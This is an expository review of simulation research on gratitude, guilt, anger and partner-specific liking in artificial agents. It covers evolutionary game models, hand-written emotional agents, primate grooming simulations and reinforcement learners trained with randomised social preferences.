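| | Against social, reformed | Against non-social, reformed | Against unemotional defector |
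|---|---|---|---|
| **Social, reformed** | 7.4 | 7.4 | −1.0 |
| **Non-social, reformed** | 7.5 | 7.5 | −10.5 |
| **Unemotional defector** | 0 | 18.0 | 0 |

Two reformed agents defect once, take a guilt penalty, and then help each other for nine rounds. Against an unemotional defector, the non-social agent takes its guilt penalty and then helps nine times without being helped in return. The social agent finds no guilt in its partner, so it keeps defecting and loses only the payoff deducted for checking.

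The table also shows why social guilt is never entirely stable. The non-social type scores slightly higher against other reformed agents because it loses no payoff to checking, so it can replace the social type. Defectors can then replace the non-social type, and social guilt can return among the defectors.

Cimpeanu and colleagues give exact conditions. They compare strategies in pairs, asking which is likelier to take over a large population of the other from a single mutant. Over ten rounds, social guilt beats unemotional defection in this sense when

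γ + 11γ*s* < 9(*b* − *c*).

At the payoffs above, this puts the guilt cost below 7.9. Agents that incur the guilt cost but go on defecting set a lower limit, because socially guilty agents mistake them for good partners and help them. To beat the non-social version of these defectors, γ must exceed *c* + γ*s*/9, which is about 1.01 here. If guilt costs an agent less than helping would, the agent can gain by accepting the penalty and continuing to defect.

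### Where guilt was stable

The simulations then included all six strategies. In a well-mixed population of 100, social guilt did well only when checking reduced an agent's payoff slightly and guilt reduced it by close to the same amount as helping. When guilt reduced payoffs more, unconditional cooperators replaced the guilty agents because cooperators never lose payoff for a first defection, and defectors then replaced the cooperators. Non-social guilt did not evolve.

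Guilt survived under a much wider range of settings when 900 agents were placed on a square grid, where each played with four neighbours and sometimes copied one that had scored better. With a benefit of 2 and a social cost of 0 or 0.1, social guilt dominated for guilt costs between about 1 and 8, nearly the whole range that the pairwise conditions allow. Non-social guilt also survived at some settings because neighbours with similar strategies shielded it from defectors.

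When the benefit rose to 4, unconditional cooperators took over much of the grid. The neighbourhood structure was then enough to keep agents helping without guilt, so the high level of cooperation at those settings is poor evidence that guilt is useful. On scale-free networks of 1,000 agents, the same benefit produced more cooperation than on the grid, and non-social guilt became common. Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute the increase in cooperation to the success of non-social guilt. Agents with this trait can be exploited, but they lose no payoff by watching their partners.

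All of this depends on partners being able to check each other's guilt. At a guilt cost of 1.5, an unreformed agent facing a socially guilty one gains 18 units over the later nine rounds but loses 15 to guilt, so it keeps only 3. An agent that displayed guilt without taking that loss would keep all 18. The model contains no such agent, although Trivers expected selection to produce individuals who fake gratitude, and the same reasoning applies to guilt. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock, who has also modelled the evolution of guilt, says that a present-day chatbot gives up almost nothing by saying sorry. She also warns against drawing strong conclusions from one simulation, since any simulation contains many assumptions.

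### How much the modellers supplied

In both Nowak and Roch's model and the guilt study, the researchers wrote the trait into the agents' strategies. A grateful agent's strategy includes a probability of helping after it receives help, and a guilty agent's strategy is to take a penalty after defecting and then start helping. Selection determined only how common these strategies became. Science News also notes that the guilt simulations did not model how guilt might first appear. Cimpeanu thinks functional counterparts of emotions could arise without a designer in groups of AIs that can mutate or reprogram themselves, but his simulations did not test this.

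The effects of population structure are the more informative results because the researchers did not build them in. The same inherited gratitude dies out among strangers but spreads along a line of neighbours, and non-social guilt disappears from a mixed population but thrives on some networks. In most of these cases, the trait lasts where its benefits go mainly to agents that respond in kind. Designers who wanted grateful agents to survive among selfish ones would therefore have to consider which agents meet, as well as the agents themselves.

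The gratitude in these models is also limited. A generous cooperator cannot take the ending into account, so it would pass help on even in a known final round, which looks like a settled habit. It responds the same way to large and small favours, and to deliberate and accidental help. It has no preferred partner, so nothing in its behaviour counts as love. The guilty agents are no closer to caring, because their strategy gives no weight to what the partner gains. Reform benefits them because of the penalty and the nine rounds of help that follow.

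A stronger test would start with agents whose strategies could link any experience to any action, and let mutation produce the link from receiving help to giving it. The memory-one strategies described earlier come closer to this, but they don't include helping third parties.

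## Agents programmed with gratitude and anger

Designers can write gratitude into an agent's program, rather than leave it to selection, and then test whether grateful agents do better and whether others treat them differently. Computer scientists tried this in the early 2010s with small hand-written programs. More recently, researchers have built similar dispositions into learning agents and language models.

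### Counting kind and unkind acts

In *Emotion as an Enabler of Co-operation* (2012), Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave agents gratitude and anger and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents that helped each other got 3 points each, and two that defected got 1 each. If only one helped, it got 0 and the defector got 5. Each game lasted 200 rounds, but the agents did not know how long it would last.

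An emotional agent repeats its last action until anger or gratitude makes it switch. Its anger rises by one each time its partner defects, and its gratitude rises by one each time its partner helps. A helping agent starts to defect when its anger reaches the anger threshold, and a defecting agent starts to help when its gratitude reaches the gratitude threshold. Each threshold can be 1, 2 or 3, which gives nine combinations, called "characters". An agent with a high anger threshold is tolerant, and one with a low gratitude threshold is responsive.

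*Modelling Emotions and Simulating their Effects on Social Interactions in Agent Systems* (Lloyd-Kelly, 2014) explains the mechanism in more detail. An agent keeps separate counts for each partner, so it can be angry with one and grateful to another. The counts don't fade with time, so three defections provoke the same anger whether they come in a row or far apart. Lloyd-Kelly calls the threshold values arbitrary because he found no psychological research to base them on.

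The table shows an agent that needs three defections to become angry and one act of help to become grateful. Its partner is a program called the tester, which defects, helps twice if the other agent put up with the defection, and then defects again.

| Round | Tester | Emotional agent | Anger after the round | Points for tester | Points for emotional agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | Helps | 1 | 5 | 0 |
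| 2 | Helps | Helps | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | Helps | Helps | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Defects | Helps | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Helps | Helps | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Helps | Helps | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | Defects | Helps | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | Helps | Defects | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | Helps | Helps | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In round 8 the agent is angry and defects, but the tester happens to help, which makes the agent grateful, clears its anger and restarts the cycle. Over 200 rounds the emotional agent scores 443 points and the tester 668, the same scores that Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues report. An agent with both thresholds at 1 retaliates after every defection, and each player then scores 533. Tolerance therefore raises the pair's total from 1,066 to 1,111, but only the tester gains.

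### How the thresholds changed the scores

Each character also played five other programs. One always defected, one always helped, one chose at random and one played tit-for-tat. The last, called joss, played tit-for-tat with a 10 per cent chance of an unprovoked defection. Adding up the points of both players over all six games gives these totals for emotional agents that began by helping:

| | 1 kind act to become grateful | 2 kind acts | 3 kind acts |
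|---|---|---|---|
| **1 defection to become angry** | 5,231 | 5,070 | 4,980 |
| **2 defections** | 5,775 | 5,242 | 5,141 |
| **3 defections** | 5,896 | 5,329 | 5,236 |

The total score was highest when agents were slow to anger and quick to feel gratitude. Most of the improvement came from the games against joss. When both thresholds were 1, a single defection by joss started a run of retaliation, and the emotional agent scored 228 on average. The most tolerant and responsive agent scored 449, and joss's score rose from 233 to 523.

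Quick gratitude mattered here as much as tolerance. Raising the gratitude threshold from 1 to 2 cut the tolerant agent's combined score with joss from 973 to 489. When the agent gets angry and defects, joss usually still helps in that round because it copies the agent's earlier help. If one kind act is enough to make the agent grateful, it starts helping again. If the agent needs two, it defects once more, joss copies the defection, and neither helps again.

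Against the random player, gratitude brought no benefit because nothing the agent did could change its partner's behaviour. An agent with an anger threshold of *a* and a gratitude threshold of *g* helps for an average of 2*a* rounds, then defects for an average of 2*g*, so it helps in a fraction *a*/(*a* + *g*) of all rounds. It scores an average of 1.5 points in a round when it helps and 3 when it defects. The most tolerant and responsive agent helps in three quarters of rounds, so it should score about 375 over a game. It averaged 372, while the agent with both thresholds at 1 averaged 449.

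Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues say that a tolerant agent gives up two points of its own score for every point that the pair gains. That is correct against the tester, but against the random player the agent lost about 77 points while the pair gained 103. Across all six opponents, the most tolerant and responsive agent's own score was slightly higher than that of the agent with both thresholds at 1 (2,662 against 2,609), entirely because of its results against joss. An agent with this kind of gratitude benefits when its partners are mostly kind but sometimes slip, and loses points when they take advantage of it.

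Cooperation also depended on the agents' first move, which the programmers chose. When the most tolerant and responsive agent began by defecting, its combined score with the tester fell from 1,111 to 400, the lowest possible. Two emotional agents that both start by defecting never help each other, because neither does anything the other could be grateful for.

### Admiration, hope and movement

In the next experiments, reported in *Developing Co-operation Through Simulated Emotional Behaviour*, Lloyd-Kelly, Atkinson and Bench-Capon placed 338 emotional agents among neighbours and added admiration, which let characters spread. Each agent compared its score with its neighbours' scores and copied the thresholds of the most successful neighbour after that neighbour had come top one, two or three times.

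The simulations covered 14 starting conditions, each with 16 arrangements of neighbours. In the arrangement with the highest total score, the most tolerant and responsive character was nearly always the most common at the end. The exceptions were populations in which 70 or 90 per cent of agents began by helping. Cooperation was easy to establish there, so agents needed less patience. When 90 per cent began by helping, intolerant characters often did well because they lost less to the few defectors.

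Admiration made agents copy whoever scored best individually, so tolerance did not spread merely because it was good for the group. But every agent could feel gratitude and anger, and none were permanent defectors like those that drove out grateful agents in the evolutionary models, so the simulation is a weaker test of whether gratitude can survive.

Lloyd-Kelly's thesis added hope to the agents' emotions and studied how established populations coped when periodic defection disrupted their cooperation. Most earlier work had given emotional agents fixed neighbours, so Collenette, Atkinson and colleagues later let them move around in *The Effect of Mobility and Emotion on Interactions in Multi-Agent Systems*.

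### Is this tit-for-tat under another name?

An emotional agent that begins by helping and has both thresholds set to 1 behaves exactly like tit-for-tat. Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues report that the two programs got identical scores in five games against the random player and five against joss. A sceptic can fairly object that the emotional agent is tit-for-tat with its parts relabelled "gratitude" and "anger".

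They reply that a rational agent works from payoffs, whereas an emotional one responds to its current state "without reference to payoffs or history". The point about payoffs is weak, because neither program calculates which action will earn more. They describe tit-for-tat as working out its partner's move from its own score, but it needs only the move itself, which the emotional agent also receives.

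The claim about history is also too strong. An agent whose anger is at two responds differently to the next defection than one whose anger is at zero, only because of what its partner did before. In his thesis, Lloyd-Kelly calls the counters "a form of memory", and the admiration paper concedes that history determines an agent's current state, although the agent discards the details. The most tolerant and responsive character needs more memory than tit-for-tat, because it has to distinguish four situations (helping after zero, one or two defections, and defecting) instead of two.

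A weaker version of the reply holds. An agent can use a running total to manage a relationship, without storing a list of events or predicting future payoffs. The other eight characters are also different strategies from tit-for-tat, as the games against joss show. But a programmer could write the same eight rules without mentioning emotion.

Like the grateful agents in the evolutionary models, these agents ignore the reason for an act. They count joss's random defections as heavily as the tester's deliberate ones. An agent that is already helping cannot become any kinder, so gratitude in this model mainly undoes anger. Models with built-in liking but no built-in reciprocity, such as some simulations of primate groups, are more useful for learning what an emotion adds.

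### Gratitude that others can predict

The Liverpool agents react to each other without forming any idea of what the other is like. In *Grateful Agents and Agents that Hold a Grudge* (2013), Pimentel proposed that an emotion is useful largely because others can recognise it. He gives the example of David, who played a strategy board game with four friends. Whenever one of them attacked him, David attacked that player until the game ended, even when this ruined his own chances. In later games his friends mostly left him alone.

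Pimentel suggests that gratitude can work as the same kind of implicit contract, and that it requires three abilities. An agent must act on the emotion, others must recognise the behaviour as part of its personality, and they must take that personality into account when they plan. In his simplest example, helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives the other agent 2, and running away changes nothing. Agent B is grateful, and A can recognise this. H means that an agent helps and R that it runs:

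| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | R | R | H | R | R | R | H | H | H | H |
| **B** | R | R | R | H | H | R | R | H | H | H |

A helps in round 3 and loses 1 unit. B helps A twice in return, which brings A 4 units. A concludes that B is probably grateful and that another gift would bring more help, so it helps again in round 7 and both keep helping. Each ends the series with 5 units instead of the 0 it would have had by running. In the next series A helps from the start and B joins in from round 2, which gives A 8 units and B 11.

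A can behave this way without caring about B, because helping a grateful agent brings A help in return. Pimentel wrote out these moves by hand as an illustration, assuming that B is grateful and that A can recognise gratitude. He did not run a simulation to test whether A would learn the pattern or mistake a chance act for gratitude.

His payoffs also imply that an agent can be too grateful. Suppose A helps once and then runs while B returns the favour twice. A earns 3 units over three rounds, the same as from steady mutual help. If B returned each favour three times, A would earn 5 units over four rounds instead of 4, so it would do better to help once every four rounds than to help in every round.

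Gratitude can also harm outsiders. In Pimentel's example with three agents, each can build up its own territory or send troops to support another. When all three build, each gains 1 unit per round. If gratitude leads two to support each other, they attack the third, and each gains 2 while the third loses 1. The total is 3 units in both cases, so the alliance only moves wealth from the outsider to the allies.

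### Newer ways of building in a disposition

Recent designers have tried to instil dispositions in agents that learn. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) discussed affinity-based reinforcement learning, in which designers specify the behaviour an agent should imitate separately from its reward. *Fog of Love* (Vishwanath and Omlin, 2026) applied this method to a board game about a couple. In each of 100 scenes, each player chooses one of three options. Each player has private goals for traits such as gentleness or curiosity, and a goal of 30 points of relationship satisfaction. Satisfaction usually rises when the players choose the same option and falls when they choose different ones.

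In one example scene, the first option raises curiosity and the third lowers gentleness. One player wants to become more curious and the other less gentle, so each picks the option that suits it and earns 1 point of reward. Because they chose differently, they each lose 3 points of satisfaction. They would each have gained 2 if they had chosen the same option.

During training, the agents maximise

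expected reward − λ*L*,

where *L* is the average squared gap between the agent's probabilities of choosing each option and the probabilities that the designers prefer. Suppose the designers want probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the agent's are 0.32, 0.05 and 0.63. *L* is then about 0.17. With λ at 5, the value that Vishwanath and Omlin used for personal traits, the penalty is about 0.8. For the relationship goal they set λ to 1,000, which makes the same gap cost 167.

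With this strong push, agents reached the satisfaction goal 95 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for agents trained on reward alone. Their success with personal traits barely changed, but their average reward fell from 29.7 to −8.0. They gave up reward for the sake of the relationship, which resembles care.

The agents may nonetheless have been coordinating without any regard for each other. Under the designers' rule, an agent favours the first option on the list that raises its satisfaction, so two agents that follow the rule will often make the same choice. In another of Vishwanath and Omlin's experiments, both agents preferred option 1, whatever it contained. They reached 68 per cent of all their goals, slightly more than the 65 per cent reached by the agents trained to value satisfaction. An agent that cared for its partner should adjust when the partner's needs change, but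 these experiments did not test for that.

Designers can also alter a language model while it runs. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes steering a model towards altruism or forgiveness by changing its internal activity. In a game about apologies, stronger steering towards altruism tripled the model's altruism ratings but raised the amount it offered by only 50 per cent. Steering towards forgiveness sometimes had the opposite effect. In a game where a partner had betrayed the model's trust, strong steering made its choices less forgiving, even though a judge rated its language as highly forgiving. The model wrote about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30.

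## Affection for particular partners in simulated primate groups

Monkeys and apes groom each other's fur, which removes parasites and calms the animal being groomed. That animal often grooms its partner in return, and some pairs stay close for years. Primatologists disagree about why. An animal might keep track of what each companion has done for it, grow fond of the companions that groom it, or groom whoever is nearby.

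*Emotional Bookkeeping and High Partner Selectivity Are Necessary* (Evers, de Vries and colleagues, 2015) tested the second explanation in a simulated group of 20 agents modelled on macaques. Under emotional bookkeeping, an animal keeps one lasting feeling about each companion but no record of separate events. As in the threshold models of gratitude, the programmers specified how favours affect behaviour. But these agents also choose whom to approach, so the simulation can show whether lasting bonds form between particular agents.

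### What an agent stores about each companion

Each agent stores two numbers, FEAR and LIKE, for each of its 19 companions. FEAR is the companion's dominance minus the agent's own, and it stays constant because the hierarchy is fixed. An agent is more likely to submit to companions it fears and less likely to attack them.

LIKE ranges from 0 to 1 and starts at 0 for everyone. Evers, de Vries and colleagues (2014), in *The EMO-Model*, explain how it changes. While A grooms B, B's satisfaction with A rises by 0.1 per minute, and once A stops it falls by 0.02 per minute. At each update the program calculates

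new LIKE = (*M* × old LIKE + *t* × satisfaction) / (*M* + *t*),

where *t* is the number of minutes since the last update and *M* is a memory setting of 720 minutes. The simulation covers only the 12 hours a day when the animals are active, so 720 minutes is one day. If B's satisfaction with A is higher than the result, B's liking jumps to the level of its satisfaction.

Suppose A grooms B for 7.5 minutes, the average time the program schedules before a groomer chooses its next action. B's satisfaction with A and its liking for A both reach 0.75. The satisfaction is gone 38 minutes after A stops, but the liking fades more slowly. Evers and colleagues call *M* the half-life of liking, so that 0.8 falls to 0.4 after a day without grooming. The formula gives 0.4 if the program applies it once, at the end of the day, but about 0.3 if the program applies it every few minutes, as it does in the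 simulation. Either way, almost no liking is left after a week without grooming.

Two five-minute grooming sessions an hour apart leave LIKE at about 0.5, the same as one such session, so LIKE does not measure the number of favours received. A single ten-minute session raises it to 1. Only the grooming that an agent receives affects its liking, so A does not like B more after grooming B. LIKE meets the bare definition of gratitude, and each agent has a separate LIKE value for each benefactor.

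### How liking and anxiety guide the choice of partner

An agent chooses among up to ten of the nearest companions it can see. It can approach a companion up to 50 metres away, but can groom or attack only those within a metre. The program assigns a probability to each possible action towards each companion, then picks one of these actions at random according to those probabilities.

Anxiety and low satisfaction make friendly behaviour more likely in general. Attacks raise anxiety, and an hour without grooming reduces satisfaction to zero. A setting called partner selectivity determines how strongly LIKE affects which companions agents approach and groom. Agents ignore LIKE when the setting is 0, and they become less likely to groom companions they do not like as it approaches 1.

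These rules can create a loop. When A grooms B, B's liking for A rises. B is then more likely to approach and groom A, which raises A's liking for B.

### Choosy agents returned more grooming

Each run simulated two years, and Evers and colleagues analysed the second. They ran the model and a control version ten times at each of five levels of selectivity, for 100 runs in all.

Their measure of reciprocity, a form of Kendall's tau, compares how much each agent grooms its various companions with how much they groom it. If A grooms B more than it grooms C, and B grooms A more than C does, the two orders agree. The measure is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never do. A second measure, evenness, is 1 for an agent that divides its grooming equally among all its companions and close to 0 for one that grooms a single partner. The 2014 paper gives these figures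 for the main version:

| Partner selectivity | Reciprocity of grooming | Reciprocity of liking | Evenness of grooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Real macaques, average (range) | 0.41 (−0.02 to 0.74) | No data | 0.52 (0.30 to 0.86) |

Without selectivity, reciprocity was slightly negative because agents groomed up the hierarchy more than down it. At a selectivity of 0.99, the two orders agreed in about 92 per cent of comparisons, making the agents more reciprocal than any of the real macaque groups. Evenness at that setting was close to the real average, but was still equivalent to an agent dividing its grooming equally among nearly ten companions over a year. Some of those companions may have been successive favourites, since the yearly figure doesn't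 show whether an agent had ten friends at once or a few at a time.

High reciprocity does not prove affection. In the control version, liking depended only on how close two agents were in rank, and grooming did not change it, yet grooming was still highly reciprocal, even at a selectivity of 0.5. Two agents close in rank will groom each other often if both prefer partners of similar rank, even though neither is responding to what the other has done.

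In the control, agents mostly groomed companions ranked just above or below them, and pairs with the same difference in rank groomed at similar rates. In the main version at a selectivity of 0.99, preferred partners came from a wider range of ranks. Two pairs with the same difference in rank could also have very different relationships. Liking predicted grooming better than rank did at selectivities of 0.95 and above, while rank predicted it slightly better at 0.5 and below.

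### How long the bonds lasted

Evers, de Vries and colleagues (2016), in *Intermediate-term emotional bookkeeping is necessary for long-term reciprocal grooming partner preferences*, also varied memory. They ran the simulation 250 times, combining each of the five levels of selectivity with no memory or a memory of three hours, a day, a week or a month. They counted B as a preferred partner of A in any month when B received more than 10 per cent of A's grooming, about twice an equal share.

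Under most settings, a preference lasted between 1.25 and 1.7 months on average, little more than the one-month minimum the method can record. The longest average, about 2.25 months, came with a one-day memory and a selectivity of 0.99. At that setting, many pairs of similar rank had preferences that lasted up to four months on average. A few preferences lasted more than a year, and one lasted the entire two years of recording. Preferences were also largely mutual at the highest selectivity with a memory of three hours or a day, where reciprocity in the total time that agents spent as preferred partners exceeded 0.875, compared with about 0.2 without selectivity.

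Very short and very long memories both prevented strong bonds. Suppose one companion grooms B for 7.5 minutes every day and another does so once a week. With a one-month memory, B's liking would be about 0.7 for the daily groomer and 0.6 for the weekly one just before each companion's next session, so even a choosy B would hardly distinguish between them. With a one-day memory, the values would be about 0.3 and almost zero. With no memory, B's liking for both would disappear within 38 minutes.

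In the original model, one session with a stranger can create strong liking, and strong liking fades fastest. Zijlstra, de Vries and Sterck (2021), in *Emotional bookkeeping and differentiated affiliative relationships*, tried rules they considered closer to the evidence from real primates. Liking grew slowly at first, and strong liking faded slowly. Bonds became more distinct and more stable, especially when liking grew slowly overall and faded at an intermediate speed. But some of this stability is built into the rules, so it is weaker evidence that lasting attachment can emerge.

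### How close this comes to love

At the best settings, these bonds come closer to love, as defined here, than the behaviour in the evolutionary and threshold models. Each bond is with a particular companion, even when others of similar rank are available, and some last for many months. No agent counts favours or calculates what it will get back. Every agent started with no liking for anyone, so the programmers did not decide who would bond with whom.

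Evers and colleagues built in the liking variable, its response to grooming and its effect on the choice of partner, so it is not surprising that agents return grooming. The more informative result is that lasting bonds formed only when agents had a particular kind of memory and were very choosy. Evers and colleagues concede that even then relationships of a year or more were very rare, so emotional bookkeeping may not be enough to explain long-term bonds in real primates.

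The agents also give up very little for each other. Grooming takes time, but it makes the groomer calmer and more satisfied, and no agent can run out of food. The model therefore cannot show care. Evers and colleagues suggest an evolutionary version in which grooming would reduce the groomer's fitness. They expect selfish agents would do well if no agents were choosy, because their neighbours would keep grooming them, but might receive less grooming if some agents were choosy.

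These bonds also depend on regular favours. If B became too ill to groom, A's liking for B would almost disappear within a week, however long they had been partners. Tooby and Cosmides argued that a friend's help matters most at such times. The rules that Zijlstra and colleagues tried would delay the decline of a strong bond but not prevent it.

### Reciprocity from proximity or remembered help

*Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model* (Puga-Gonzalez, Hildenbrandt and Hemelrijk, 2009) describes a simulation, GrooFiWorld, whose agents have none of this partner-specific memory. The 12 agents stay in a group, compete for dominance and groom to reduce their anxiety. They can perceive each other's rank but cannot recognise individuals. Evers and colleagues report that grooming was still reciprocal, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 at two levels of aggression. Without the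 spatial structure, the correlations fell to −0.52 and 0.00.

Proximity can explain this result. Losers flee from winners, and over time agents of similar rank end up near each other. Agents that are often near each other groom each other because they are the easiest partners to reach. In a later version, FriendsWorld, the program labels the top quarter of each agent's grooming partners as its "friends". Agents prefer to approach their friends, but do not favour them when choosing whom to groom.

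Campennì and Schino took the opposite approach in a 2014 model whose agents have memories but no locations. At each step, one of 50 agents helps whichever member of a random set of candidates has helped it most. Help was reciprocal, and some pairs exchanged far more of it than others. Longer memories strengthened both effects, because these agents can tell which of two others has helped them more even when the difference is tiny.

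This result shows that agents can develop different reciprocal relationships by remembering help, without any variable that represents an emotion. The word "necessary" in the title of the 2015 paper is therefore too strong as a general claim. Evers and colleagues showed the narrower point that, in their model, a fixed preference for similar rank could not produce bonds specific to particular partners.

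### How to tell the explanations apart

Field researchers can test whether rank explains grooming by checking whether pairs of animals equally far apart in rank groom at similar rates. Evers and colleagues cite data on 1,212 pairs of female baboons not related through their mothers, in which rank difference explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in bond strength. Age difference explained about the same, and kinship, measured in a larger set of pairs, explained 22 per cent. A pair's own history could account for much of the remaining variation, but so could chance or unmeasured factors.

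Researchers can also control for proximity statistically. Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez (2012), in *An Individual-Oriented Model on the Emergence of Support in Fights*, removed the effects of rank and proximity when testing whether their agents returned support in fights. With grooming, this method could hide a real bond, since animals may stay close because they like each other.

Moving the partners would be a more direct test. A researcher could wait until A strongly prefers B, then move B 20 metres away and replace it with C, an agent with almost the same rank as B but little history with A. If proximity or rank guides A, it should groom C about as readily as it groomed B. If emotional bookkeeping guides A, it should be more likely to approach B again.

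Varying the length of grooming sessions could distinguish this form of emotional bookkeeping from a running total. An agent that adds up minutes would respond equally to one ten-minute session and two five-minute sessions an hour apart. Under the EMO-model's rule, the single session would create about twice as much liking as the two shorter ones.

Evers and colleagues suggest following new relationships between real primates from the start to see how grooming develops. Experiments that control for distance have found that primates provide benefits to close associates more often than to random group members. This fits a lasting attitude towards particular partners, but Evers and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no convincing evidence of emotional bookkeeping in real primates.

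## Reciprocity learned by reinforcement learners with uncertain social preferences

In the primate simulations and the models of gratitude and anger, programmers wrote the link between receiving a favour and responding in a friendly way. A reinforcement learner starts without that link, so any habit of returning favours must come from training. But two selfish learners in a prisoner's dilemma usually learn from each other not to help.

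### Why selfish learners stop helping

In the payoff table used earlier, helping takes one unit from the helper and gives the other agent three. Suppose two agents learn this game by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates what each action is worth and corrects the estimate after every round. The general rule, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set out, also counts expected later rewards. For an agent that has no memory and considers only the present round, it reduces to

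new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × payoff,

where α is the size of the correction. With α at 0.1 and both estimates starting at 0, one round of mutual help raises A's estimate for helping to 0.2. If A then refuses while B helps, A's estimate for refusing rises to 0.3. Over many rounds the estimates settle near the average payoffs, which depend on how often the partner helps:

| Chance that the partner helps | Value of helping | Value of refusing | Average payoff if both help this often |
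|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Refusing stays one unit ahead in every row, so each agent keeps moving towards it, and both become poorer as they do.

Memory helps only if the partner's behaviour already depends on how the agent has treated it. If A values the next round at 0.9 of the present one and loses one unit by helping B, then helping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that B helps next round by more than 0.37. When B plays tit-for-tat, A's help raises that chance from 0 to 1, so A would soon learn to help. But an untrained B acts more or less at random, whether or not A has helped. Both agents therefore learn to refuse before either has learned to return a favour. Du and colleagues describe the underlying problem as non-stationarity, meaning that each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents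 are learning too.

### Baker's randomised rewards

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, got round this by changing the agents' rewards during training and restoring purely selfish rewards for the test. At the start of each training game, the program divides the agents at random into groups, some of which may contain a single agent. Each agent then receives a random share in its own payoff and in those of its group, and the program scales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose it draws 0.9 and 0.6 for A's shares in its own and B's payoffs, and 0.9 and 0.1 for B's shares in its own and A's. After scaling, the matrix is:

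| | Share of A's payoff | Share of B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **A's reward** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **B's reward** | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In Baker's version of the prisoner's dilemma, helping takes two units from the helper and gives the other agent four. If A helps, its reward changes by −2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.4, a gain of 0.4. If B helps, its reward changes by −2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1, a loss of 1.4. So in this game A should help even if B never does, and B should help only if it expects help in return.

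With these payoffs, an agent gains from helping in a single round if its welfare weight for its partner is above one half. When there are two agents, half of the training games put them in separate groups, where both are purely selfish. In the other half, each agent's weight exceeds one half in about three quarters of those games. The agents therefore meet both generous and selfish partners throughout training, whereas ordinary selfish learners soon meet only defectors.

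Each agent sees only its own copy of the true matrix with random noise added, along with a number for how noisy each entry is. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a true share of 0.4 will appear as 0.9 or more about one time in six. The program draws the noise level separately for each agent, so A may know the true values almost exactly while B knows almost nothing about them.

Baker expected this to make agents react to each other. When only one player on a team knows the task, the others have to follow that player's lead. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know whether its partner is a friend can learn something from how the partner behaves. If B helps A, the two are more likely to be in the same group. A's own reward then probably includes part of B's payoff, so A is likely to gain by helping B in return.

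In the test, each agent sees the matrix accurately and is rewarded only with its own payoff, so helping no longer gives it a share of its partner's gains.

### Returned help, reputation and teams

Each round of the two-agent game had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, so games lasted ten rounds on average. Agents trained on selfish rewards alone ended up always defecting. Agents trained with Baker's method helped each other in the selfish test, and they learned to do so sooner when the maximum noise was higher. They also defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always helped, which meets the bare definition of gratitude towards the partner.

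A second experiment tested reputation. Three agents watched every round, but only two, chosen at random, played. In one test, Baker had an agent only watch until the final round, when it played against a program that had always helped the third agent or always defected against it. The trained agent usually treated the program as the program had treated the third agent. Selfishly trained agents never learned to do this, and neither did agents trained with mixed rewards but no noise.

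This is downstream reciprocity rather than gratitude, because the program had done nothing for the agent. It also makes the agent's behaviour in the first result look more calculating, because an agent that responds to a favour it has only watched may just be learning who is worth helping.

A harder reputation test gave weaker results. An agent first built up a relationship with another trained agent. That partner then played against an agent that always defected, and finally the first agent played with both of them. It should have helped its old partner and refused to help the defector. In some runs it helped its partner up to 60 per cent more often than the defector, but only when training had included many games against older versions of the agents.

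Baker also tried a game, Prisoner's Buddy, in which five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. If Alice chooses Bob and he doesn't choose her, she loses 2 and he gains 1. Selfish learners ended up with no partners and no points. Agents trained with mixed rewards formed pairs, and many pairs lasted almost the whole game.

These pairs resemble attachments, but Baker seems to overstate the temptation to leave. Suppose Alice and Bob are a pair and Eve also chooses Alice. If Alice switches to Eve while Bob still chooses her, she gets 2 points from Eve and 1 from Bob. If she stays with Bob, she gets 2 from him and 1 from Eve. Assuming these points add up, she never gains in that round by leaving a partner who is about to choose her again, so a pair can last without any loyalty.

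In Oasis, a simulated physical world, three agents had to eat to survive and there was enough food for only two. They could attack one another, and an agent that died lost 100 points and had to wait before returning. Agents trained with mixed rewards died less often than selfish ones. At the highest noise setting, a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths, because the other two had formed an alliance and kept it away from the food. Two grateful allies also attack a third agent in Pimentel's example, but here the alliance emerged in training. Training was slow, with 1,000 steps requiring about 3.8 million games, and agents that Baker assigned to fixed teams still did better.

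### Which conditions mattered

Baker repeated the two-agent experiment with changes to the method. When both agents received the same noisy copy of the matrix, they never learned to return help and ended up defecting. When their copies differed but had the same noise level, they learned to help each other but often kept helping a partner that always defected. Reciprocity was strongest when one agent could be better informed than the other.

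The way agents shared rewards also mattered. Reciprocity never emerged when shares were nearly equal and there was no noise, probably because the agents had nothing to find out about each other, so they could help their own group and refuse everyone else, whatever anybody did. Finally, each agent normally had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a version from earlier in training. This made reciprocity much more stable, presumably because the earlier versions behaved differently from current ones.

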